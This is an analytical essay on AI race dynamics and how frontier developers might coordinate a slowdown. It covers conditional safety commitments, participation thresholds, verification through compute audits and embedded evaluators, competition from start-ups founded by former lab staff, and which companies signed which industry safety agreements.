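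More teams make a narrow lead more likely. With μ and e both equal to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(n × e), and the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. So the race is more dangerous when teams know more about it. But when skill matters much more than corner-cutting, teams can be careful without losing much of their chance of winning. With μ equal to 5 and e still equal to 1, five teams that didn't know anyone's skill would all take full precautions.

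The model describes what happens when cooperation fails, and it rules out promises, inspections and second chances from the start. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make developers cooperate. They identify five conditions:

- High trust: each developer expects the others to cooperate.
- Shared upside: all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
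- Low exposure: a developer loses little if it cooperates and others do not.
- Low advantage: a developer gains little by exploiting others' restraint.
- Shared downside: all suffer if nobody cooperates.

An example shows how these conditions work together. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each should race whatever it expects the other to do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the danger of racing alone reduces its payoff from 4 to 2. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is more than one half. Its best choice now depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back.

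Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race between countries to build superintelligence has this second form, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that an AI powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage would also endanger that country, and might provoke its rivals to attack first. A government that accepts this has good reason to hold back if it can confirm that others are doing so. A company's position is less clear, because its investors and staff are rewarded for finishing first, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

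### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer risks less by committing to restraint only if its rivals do the same, because it gives up nothing if they refuse. The leading companies' safety frameworks already contain such conditions, though their effects differ.

If a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities but no comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company weaken its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

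OpenAI still applied the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. But OpenAI had already said that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. That much overhead makes it tempting to relax the monitoring if a rival does not take on the same burden.

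Anthropic's original policy included a unilateral commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as PC Gamer quotes it. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

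| Company | Condition | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may relax its own, within the limits above |
| Anthropic | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
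| Anthropic | All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | It will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic | A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

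The two promises to delay leave out the situation that seems most likely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within a few months of one another, so Anthropic may have no clear lead when it builds such a model. If even one close competitor then lacks strong safety measures, the other promise does not apply either. A careless developer could thus release Anthropic from its commitment without having signed anything. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may still pause whenever it sees fit. The postponement it announced in November shows that it sometimes will, but rivals cannot rely on this as they could on a promise.

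Google DeepMind has given a reason for developers to act together but has not tied it to a specific trigger. In version 3.0 of its framework, it described frontier safety as a global public good and said that measures are "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole", as quoted in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. Version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), followed in April.

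Anthropic's revision also weakens trust just as companies need it for future agreements. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old commitment as covering both development and deployment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider such promises worthless. However, rivals could never safely base their plans on a promise that a company would abandon under pressure, and an honest condition at least lets them see what they would have to do.

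### How conditions spread restraint or undo it

OpenAI's clause limits how far safeguards can fall. Suppose every developer in a group adopts it, and an outsider releases a dangerous model with very weak safeguards. Each member may then weaken its own safeguards, but only to just above the outsider's level, and it may not cite another member's lower standard to go below that member. An open-weight release could make the lower level permanent.

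The clause makes more sense for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already get help from an unprotected model, a second model with slightly weaker safeguards may add little danger. Accident risks add up across developers, so one company's carelessness gives another no reason to be careless. Read strictly, OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out relaxing protection against accidents.

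Promises to match others' restraint can build a coalition step by step. For example, five developers might set different conditions: A holds back unconditionally, B joins if one other developer does, C needs two others, D three and E four. A's decision then brings in B, followed by C, D and E. If B had also needed two others, A would have remained alone, even though only B's condition had changed.

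Under the same conditions, a single departure can end the coalition. If A leaves, E has only three partners and needs four, so it leaves too. D then has two and needs three, so it leaves. C has one and needs two, so it also leaves, and B is left by itself. The coalition would be more stable if the developers required slightly fewer partners than they had. For example, if E would stay with three partners, then B, C, D and E would all stay after A left.

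A first mover can matter even if its own restraint gains hardly any time. Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators led OpenAI to join, and OpenAI began its first assessments in November. No rival has yet joined the 14-day waiting period, perhaps because it is more burdensome to copy or because no rival has made a promise that the waiting period would trigger.

Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If developer A promises to slow down once B does, and B promises to slow down once A does, both can keep their promises without slowing down. They need a common starting date, or someone to collect their signatures and announce when enough have signed.

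### Starting only when enough have joined

Treaties solve this problem with a minimum-participation rule. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. Early signatories therefore did not risk having to cut their consumption while most of the market carried on. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. It also threatened trade sanctions against defectors, as McEvoy and Stranlund note, so its success does not show what a participation rule can do by itself.

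Such a rule can also make a larger coalition stable. In the seven-developer example, suppose the agreement takes effect only if all seven sign. If one developer refuses, there is no agreement and that developer gets 0. If it signs along with the others, it gets 1.8, so every developer should sign.

The weakness of a threshold is that the other developers might not keep to it. If six had signed and the seventh refused, the six could drop the threshold and still gain 1.4 each. The seventh would then get 2.4, more than it would by joining, so it has reason to refuse if it expects them to do that. A threshold works best when the signatories cannot easily change it, or when going ahead without the missing developer would be pointless, as a delay would be if that developer were close to the lead.

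Montreal's two-thirds rule would not suit an agreement on delay. Developers with 90 percent of the world's AI compute could sign and still gain no time if the one outside were level with the leader. The rule would have to depend on the lag of the nearest outsider, which sets the limit in the delay formula. An agreement for a six-month slowdown, if competition law allowed it, could take effect once:

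- at least five frontier developers have signed;
- no outsider is within six months of the leader on either of two capability indexes that the signatories have chosen in advance;
- every signatory has independent evaluators and audited compute records in place.

The second condition gives any outsider near the front a veto. By some measures that would include Moonshot or MiniMax, so American companies might be unable to start without a Chinese signature. A graduated rule would avoid this by making the length of the slowdown depend on who joins. Among the invented developers, A, B and C could start a slowdown of up to four months, which could extend to eight if D and E also joined. D's refusal would then shorten the slowdown without preventing it. But D would have less reason to join, knowing that the others would go ahead anyway. Negotiators would have to choose between a rule that puts pressure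 on reluctant developers and one that still achieves something if they refuse.

For accident risk, a rule like the Montreal Protocol's makes more sense, because each developer's precautions help even if a rival stays out. The threshold could be a share of the computing power used to train and run frontier models, although a careless company may be more dangerous than others with the same share.

### Seeing who has defected

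None of these arrangements works if members can cheat in secret. Schelling noted that people can reveal or conceal some choices, such as carrying a loaded gun, and that enforcement depends on whether others can observe each person's choice or only the total. Observers can learn something about overall progress from model releases, but only months after it happens.

McEvoy and Stranlund extend the simple model by letting members pay for an inspector. A member that secretly stops holding back saves 1 and loses the 0.4 that its own restraint gave it, so it gains 0.6. If each member pays 0.3 for inspections, and this buys a 30 percent chance of catching a cheat, a fine of 2 cancels the gain. Members could pay a deposit so that the inspector can collect the fine.

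Inspection raises the cost of membership to 1.3, so the smallest worthwhile coalition grows from three to four. With four members and three outsiders, the seven developers gain 6.0 in total, more than the 5.4 they gain when three members trust one another at no cost. But if inspection cost each member 2, even a coalition of all seven would lose by joining, so no agreement would form. McEvoy and Stranlund find that unreliable inspections strengthen both effects, so fewer agreements form, but those that do have more members.

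Speed matters as much as accuracy. Let v be the value to a member of each month of joint restraint, and g the extra gain from each month of secret research. If the others discover the cheating after T months and the agreement collapses with D months originally left, the cheat gains g × T and loses v × (D − T). Cheating pays if

T > D × v/(v + g).

If a month of secretly breaking the agreement is worth five times as much to a developer as a month of joint restraint, the others must discover the breach within a sixth of the remaining time to deter it. That gives them a month when six months remain, but only about ten days when two months remain. An agreement with a fixed end date therefore becomes more tempting to break as the date approaches. Members could reduce the temptation by renewing the agreement well before it expires.

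Embedded evaluators could detect some kinds of cheating quickly. Amodei also wants them to report incidents and examine how companies train their models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company's protocols cover conversations with employees, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. Evaluators with this remit could find out that a company had switched off a safeguard, but they might not notice that it had moved a fifth of its chips back to capability research.

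Compute records would show that more directly. Larsen and Dean propose audited logs in which each entry would give a job's chip-hours, who ran it and, depending on the type of job, the model, code or data involved. AI and human reviewers would classify the jobs. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it said did not advance capabilities.

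Lifland argues that almost every form of pacing needs records of the jobs a company runs on its chips, including rules that are not about compute. Auditors cannot confirm that a company is waiting before it uses a new model if the company has chips they do not know about, so they also need an inventory of all its chips. For an agreement that includes China, finding undeclared data centres could be the hardest part.

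The records will never be exact. Larsen and Dean think their basic method would not withstand a determined attempt to cheat, but that stronger measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company with a 15 percent cap on capability research could be using 21 percent. The agreement would be weaker but still useful, since the company in their example would use about three times as much without a cap. Publishing the records every two weeks would deter cheating in the early months of the six-month agreement above, but would be too slow near its end. Auditors with continuous access could warn the other members sooner.

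In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, companies that learn exactly how close their rivals are may cut more corners, which is a reason for coalition members to be careful about what they disclose. But the model doesn't include an agreement that sharing information could help protect, and members need to know whether others are complying more than how capable their systems are. Auditors could examine the detailed records in confidence and tell the other members only whether each company had stayed within the limit. The participation rule still requires some measure of each developer's lag, but an outside body could hold those results and announce only whether the agreement had met its conditions.

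## Laboratories founded by former staff

An agreement to slow down binds the companies that sign it, but their employees can still leave and start one that hasn't signed. Discovery Loop, co-founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, is one such company. Reuters (2026) reported on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and OpenAI published their latest proposals, that it had raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, usually the first money a start-up raises from investors.

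A coalition could therefore become insufficient without losing a member. The argument that this will happen has four premises: staff who leave take their knowledge with them, investors will fund them, a new company can buy or rent compute, and restraint gives ambitious staff a reason to leave.

### Four entrants that came close to the frontier

In early 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. They included Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked on scaling laws. The company raised $124 million that May and $580 million in April 2022, and Google and Amazon later supplied billions of dollars and much of its computing power. The first Claude model came out in March 2023 and was roughly as good as the model behind the original ChatGPT, released four months earlier. A year later, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on many standard tests.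 By mid-November 2026 OpenAI's best model trailed only Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It raised about $12 billion in 2024 and installed 100,000 Nvidia chips at a data centre in Memphis in about four months, then doubled the number. Grok 3, which xAI trained there, came out in February 2025 at or near the top of public rankings. The company has since fallen behind overall but remains strong in some areas. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's model led the index, but Grok 4.7 beat it on a test of office work.

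Mistral started a month after xAI with far less money. Its founders, Arthur Mensch from DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta, raised €105 million in their first few months. Two years later, its Medium 3 model was about eight months behind the leaders. Its open-weight models have since fallen further behind. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), a score of 31 would have been enough to lead all open-weight models from outside China in early November 2026, while the best closed models scored almost 60.

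DeepSeek came from a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, rather than from a leading laboratory. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the fund, founded DeepSeek in mid-2023, hired mostly young graduates of Chinese universities and used chips the fund had bought before the United States restricted exports. Its R1 model of January 2025 came close to OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. High-Flyer had already done AI research for years, so the 18 months between DeepSeek's founding and R1 understate the time it needed. In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) placed DeepSeek and Zhipu ahead of every other developer whose model weights were already public.

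### Two that have not, so far

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) describes two years of near silence in which the company had no product, revenue or published research, yet investors put in $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Total investment had reached $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). One investor had said the first model would come out that month. The company had no model in the top ten of the December ranking.

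Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 with Schulman and other former colleagues. They raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before they had a model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes their first, from July 2026, as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". In blind comparisons of web applications, human judges rated it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then five months old. It did much worse on a broad index. Inkling-Small, a lighter version with similar results, scored 13.

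Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31 three months later. Part of the increase came from longer reasoning, since the model produced about four times as many tokens per task. Two weeks after Inkling 2 Small's release, the third-place model on the index scored 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

| Company | Founded | First model near the frontier | Time taken | Late 2026 |
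|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | About 2 years, 3 to draw level | First |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months | Outside the top ten |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Medium 3, May 2025 | 25 months at most | Open-weight models below 31 points |
| DeepSeek | Mid-2023 | R1, January 2025 | About 18 months | Among the best open-weight developers |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | None public | 30 months so far | No model in the top ten |
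| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | None on a broad index | 22 months so far | 31 points |

The successes are a biased sample, because people remember the companies that caught up. Inflection, which Suleyman co-founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion the next year and released a model that came close to GPT-4 in March 2024. That month Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff. Adept, another 2022 start-up with founders from Google and OpenAI, raised over $400 million before Amazon hired its leaders. Many smaller companies never trained a competitive model.

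The fastest entrant limits how long a coalition can delay development, so one success can shorten the delay even if most new laboratories fail. Suppose former staff start ten serious laboratories in a year, and each has a 10 percent chance of nearing the frontier. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. If each has only a 5 percent chance, it is 40 percent.

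### What departing staff take with them

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former CTO, had more inside knowledge of OpenAI than most start-ups, but it still relied on published methods and a rival's outputs, both from China, for its first model, Inkling. Citing the Financial Times, 董, in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, reports that Inkling's design drew on DeepSeek-V3 and that the company refined the model with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company did its own pretraining, on 45 trillion tokens.

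Former staff of leading laboratories are probably neither necessary nor sufficient for a new company to catch up. They are not allowed to take code, data or model weights with them, and what they remember soon goes out of date. They also lose access to their former employer's unreleased models, which the leading companies increasingly use for research. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with hardly anyone from a leading laboratory. Experienced people still save a new company from expensive mistakes, and their names attract investors.

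A slowdown among the leading developers would make a departing researcher's knowledge more valuable, because it would stay current for longer. The researcher could also take unused training methods, the software overhang that worries Lifland, to a company free to apply them long before the agreement ends.

### Money and compute

There is strong evidence that investors will fund former staff. David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The company is valued at $5 billion and has recruited more DeepMind veterans (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Former DeepMind researchers also founded Emulate to build models that simulate environments, and in September it was in talks to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’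 startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also left to work on models of the physical world.

Several of these companies may never compete with Claude or GPT. Dina (2026) reports in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was seeking $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a company that had no name or product. A company like that would not undermine an agreement to limit general capability, though it might matter for one on biology.

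A billion dollars also buys less than it used to. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. A new company can raise enough for one serious attempt, but it needs several times as much for the next one to stay near the frontier. Thinking Machines was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Early reports put the amount at $1 billion or more. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) gives a later figure of $5 billion to $6 billion.

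Nvidia's part in that deal suggests that well-known founders can also get chips. Thinking Machines trained Inkling-Small on Nvidia's GB300 systems, and Safe Superintelligence gained access to the newer Vera Rubin platform in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). But access to the best chips does not give a company as many of them as Google has. By the square-root rule that Parrack's estimates imply, a company with a quarter of a leader's compute works at half the leader's speed, and a company with a twenty-fifth of the compute works at a fifth of the speed. Entrants also depend on a handful of suppliers, who could refuse to supply them.

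### Would restraint drive people out?

Researchers have been founding companies at a high rate even though no agreement on restraint is in force. Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI about its direction, Sutskever wanted a laboratory with a single goal and no product deadlines, and Silver wanted to pursue a particular method. New entrants would therefore be a danger even if restraint caused no departures, though it could cause more.

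Many of the most senior researchers would probably welcome a slowdown. Among the comments published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race "deadly", and Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. These people chose to sign, so their views are weak evidence of what colleagues who did not sign think. If the leading companies employed 5,000 researchers between them and 99 percent were content to slow down, the other 50 would still be enough to start a laboratory.

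Those 50 would also be the least likely to accept the agreement later. A founder who left because Anthropic had slowed down would have hired people and raised money on the understanding that the new company would not slow down. A founder who left to try a new method might not object to joining.

The design of the agreement affects how many researchers leave. A complete halt leaves capability researchers without work in their field, while a cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose allows some of that research to continue. Anthropic has moved some of its senior capability staff to security and alignment, which gives them difficult work but not necessarily the work they joined to do. Pay and unvested shares also give staff a reason to stay, although a start-up valued in the billions can compete on both.

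### What made the difference

Compute explains more than talent about which of these companies caught up, because nearly all of them had talented staff. xAI had one of the largest clusters in the world when it trained Grok 3, DeepSeek began with a stock of chips that few Chinese start-ups could match, and Anthropic drew on two of the biggest cloud companies. Capital mattered mainly because it paid for the compute and because it kept coming, which meant Anthropic could lose money for years before it led.

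Copying helps a company approach the frontier, but there is little evidence that it can take a company beyond the frontier. Thinking Machines had a public design and a rival's outputs to work from and still scored about half as much as the leaders. DeepSeek's best work relied heavily on its own efficiency improvements.

The comparison is rough, partly because the companies have different aims. Thinking Machines sells models that customers can adapt with their own data, so it may not be putting all its resources into getting the highest score. It is also young. Twenty-two months after they were founded, xAI had not yet released Grok 3 and Anthropic had not released anything. Safe Superintelligence may have a strong model that nobody outside the company has tested.

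Compute might also matter less in future. According to 机器之心, Sutskever argues that adding data and chips will no longer bring the fundamental leaps of the past decade and that AI has returned to an age of research. If so, a small laboratory with a better idea could pass the leaders without first catching up in the usual way, and past catch-up times would be a poor guide. The laboratory could also escape a rule written for today's models. For example, a limit on how well a model predicts text might not catch a system that learns mainly by trial and error, as Silver's is meant to.

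### How long a coalition has

An entrant has to be founded, match the leaders' existing models and then advance to capability level L on its own. Its arrival, in months after the agreement begins, is

arrival = s + m + w/r,

where s is the time until its founding, m the time it needs to match the leaders' present models, w the time a leader would have needed to get from there to L, and r the entrant's research speed as a fraction of the leader's. Suppose L is six months of a leader's work away and the entrant has a quarter of a leader's compute, so that r is one half.

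| Invented entrant | s | m | w/r | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New company that starts from scratch | 2 | 22 | 12 | 36 months |
| New company that starts from a good open-weight model | 2 | 8 | 12 | 22 months |
| Existing start-up, already part of the way there | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 months |

The 22 months in the first row is typical of the companies that succeeded, but the other values of m are guesses. With a twenty-fifth of a leader's compute, all three would arrive 18 months later. If the entrant could match a leader's speed, all three would arrive six months sooner.

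On these figures, a coalition that wants six to nine months of restraint can ignore companies that do not exist yet. One that wants the year or two Amodei hopes for should watch Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines from the start, and perhaps any company founded in the first few months. Over the many years Lifland considers necessary, new companies could keep appearing, and no fixed list of members would be enough.

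Training costs can delay or hasten a new laboratory's arrival at the frontier. In an open race, costs rise with the frontier and keep most entrants out. A slowdown weakens that barrier because the frontier stops moving while better methods make it cheaper to reach. If a training run to L would cost $10 billion today and the compute required falls threefold each year, the run would cost $3.3 billion after one year and $1.1 billion after two. If the race had continued, with costs multiplying by 2.4 each year, a run at the frontier would cost about $58 billion after two years.

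After two years, a single seed round the size of Discovery Loop's could pay for the run. But a company needs much more than one run, and if it can spend only a third of its money on that run, it would have to wait almost three years. The threefold fall in cost would also slow if the leading companies stopped the research that produces better methods.

Recent progress at Thinking Machines shows how quickly some costs can fall. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), published two weeks after Inkling's release, reported that Inkling-Small matched the larger model with about a quarter of the parameters. Small companies can also use AI in place of staff. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small prepared the data, compared training methods and fine-tuned a small Alibaba model by itself in a little over four hours.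 This cost $426 and reduced the Alibaba model's prediction error by about 15 percent. Fine-tuning a small model is far easier than building a frontier one, but it used to take a skilled engineer.

### Keeping staff from competing

The most direct remedy is a non-compete clause, which bars employees from working for or founding a rival for some time after they leave. A twelve-month clause would add up to a year to s. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all based in California, where such clauses have been void since 1872 except in a few cases, such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the state's law has explicitly covered contracts that employees signed elsewhere. Companies can still sue people who take trade secrets, but that does not prevent former staff from using their general skill and experience.

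Congress could override California's ban on non-compete clauses for a small group of frontier researchers. The objection is that many people leave for good reasons. A twelve-month clause at OpenAI would have delayed Anthropic, whose founders wanted to take safety more seriously. Such clauses would also weaken one of the few ways worried employees can put pressure on their employer, and they would not affect entrants like DeepSeek. British law permits reasonable non-compete terms, and Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to them for up to a year, yet Silver still recruited from there. A clause would delay a new laboratory by months at most, which is useful only if the coalition needs a delay of that length.

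Investors could put conditions on their funding, for example that a company must accept the coalition's rules once it comes within a year of the frontier. This would target the right companies without stopping anyone from changing jobs. It would fail if even one rich investor declined to impose the condition, because founders in demand can choose whose money to take. It would also have missed two of the four entrants that came close to the frontier, because Musk could invest his own money and raise more from people who trusted him, and Liang financed DeepSeek from his hedge fund.

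Members could also hire the founders back or buy their companies, as Microsoft in effect did with Inflection and Amazon with Adept. Thinking Machines lost co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta in October 2025 and co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz to OpenAI in January 2026. Large companies make such hires and purchases for ordinary business reasons, and these have probably removed more potential outsiders than any safety policy has. But as a deliberate policy, this would reward people for starting laboratories that threaten the agreement, and so encourage more of them.

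### Admitting entrants early

A more promising approach is to bring new companies in while they are still far behind. A company that is behind gives up little by accepting a limit it will not reach for two years, and in return it could get help with safety testing and security. Some new companies may be willing to join. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company launched the model with its weights closed and planned to publish them only after outside testing. This precaution is modest, but a company determined to move fast would have skipped it.

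A company that joined two years behind would sacrifice nothing by keeping its promise at first, and it could leave when it drew level, just as its membership became pivotal. Members could ask for commitments that are harder to reverse, such as evaluators inside the company and audited compute records from the first large training run, so that they would at least see a departure coming. But these demands are a greater burden for a company of 100 people than for Google. If they were too heavy, small companies would stay out of the coalition and keep competing, and the demands would support the suspicion that the leaders want to protect their position.

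Early admission also makes the coalition larger and more fragile. A rule that applied only above a certain amount of training compute would exempt most start-ups, but the threshold would have to fall as methods improved, or developers could reach L with less compute than the rule covered. A law like Amodei's would cover American latecomers even if they didn't want to join, but founders who objected could set up abroad. Former DeepMind and Meta staff have already founded laboratories in Paris and London. Founders who left would still need investors, chips and colleagues willing to move, and starting a company would take them longer than it would near their old employer.

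## Who has signed commitments and who has stayed out

Since 2023, AI developers have made five sets of safety commitments and founded one industry body. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three leading companies, have joined all of them except one set that only Chinese companies signed. None of the six limits how fast its members may advance, but the membership lists still show which companies will sign a text together and which texts they refuse.

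### Six agreements since 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included internal and external expert testing of new models before release, and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Few of the companies that joined later were trying to build the most capable general models, so their joining extended the commitments to little more of frontier AI development.

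Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month as the first White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum funds safety research and lets members compare their methods. In 2025 the members also agreed to tell one another about threats and weaknesses they discover, but the Forum has no authority over what they build.

The first sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, MiniMax, 01.AI and Magic joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds for intolerable risk and explaining how it would stay below them. Each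 also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has reached them.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a state-backed association. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to stop if risks reached a certain level.

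The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and covers risk assessment, outside evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents. About 25 companies had signed the whole Code by the start of August 2025, many of them small firms that do not build models near the frontier. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

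The latest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The table compares it with the others, except the Chinese commitments, which no Western company signed. The table shows the Forum's members as of mid-2024 and the Code's signatories as of August 2025, and it includes companies that joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments late.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul 2024 | EU Code 2025 | Accord 2026 |
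|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | No | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
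| Zhipu | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence | No | No | No | No | No |

### The Accord's four layers

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had refused the European Code, wrote the first draft of the American Accord. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he got the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. He circulated a draft before a White House lunch the following week, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win over the other guests. President Trump signed the Accord with Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

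The text fills a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and auditing that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems in unintended ways.
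2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

All four layers concern safeguards, and none limits capabilities. A company could meet all four while training the strongest model it can afford as fast as it can. The layers do not cap the compute a company spends on capability research, require a waiting period between models, or oblige a company to stop training while it repairs a fault. On the day he signed, Trump promised never to hold back a technology that he expects to outdo the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump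 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Yet the Accord has almost exactly the members that a slowdown would need. Its signatories are Nvidia, which matters mainly for its chips, and the five developers probably within six months of the lead: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. If the same companies signed a different agreement, one that committed them to slowing down, it could gain about half a year.

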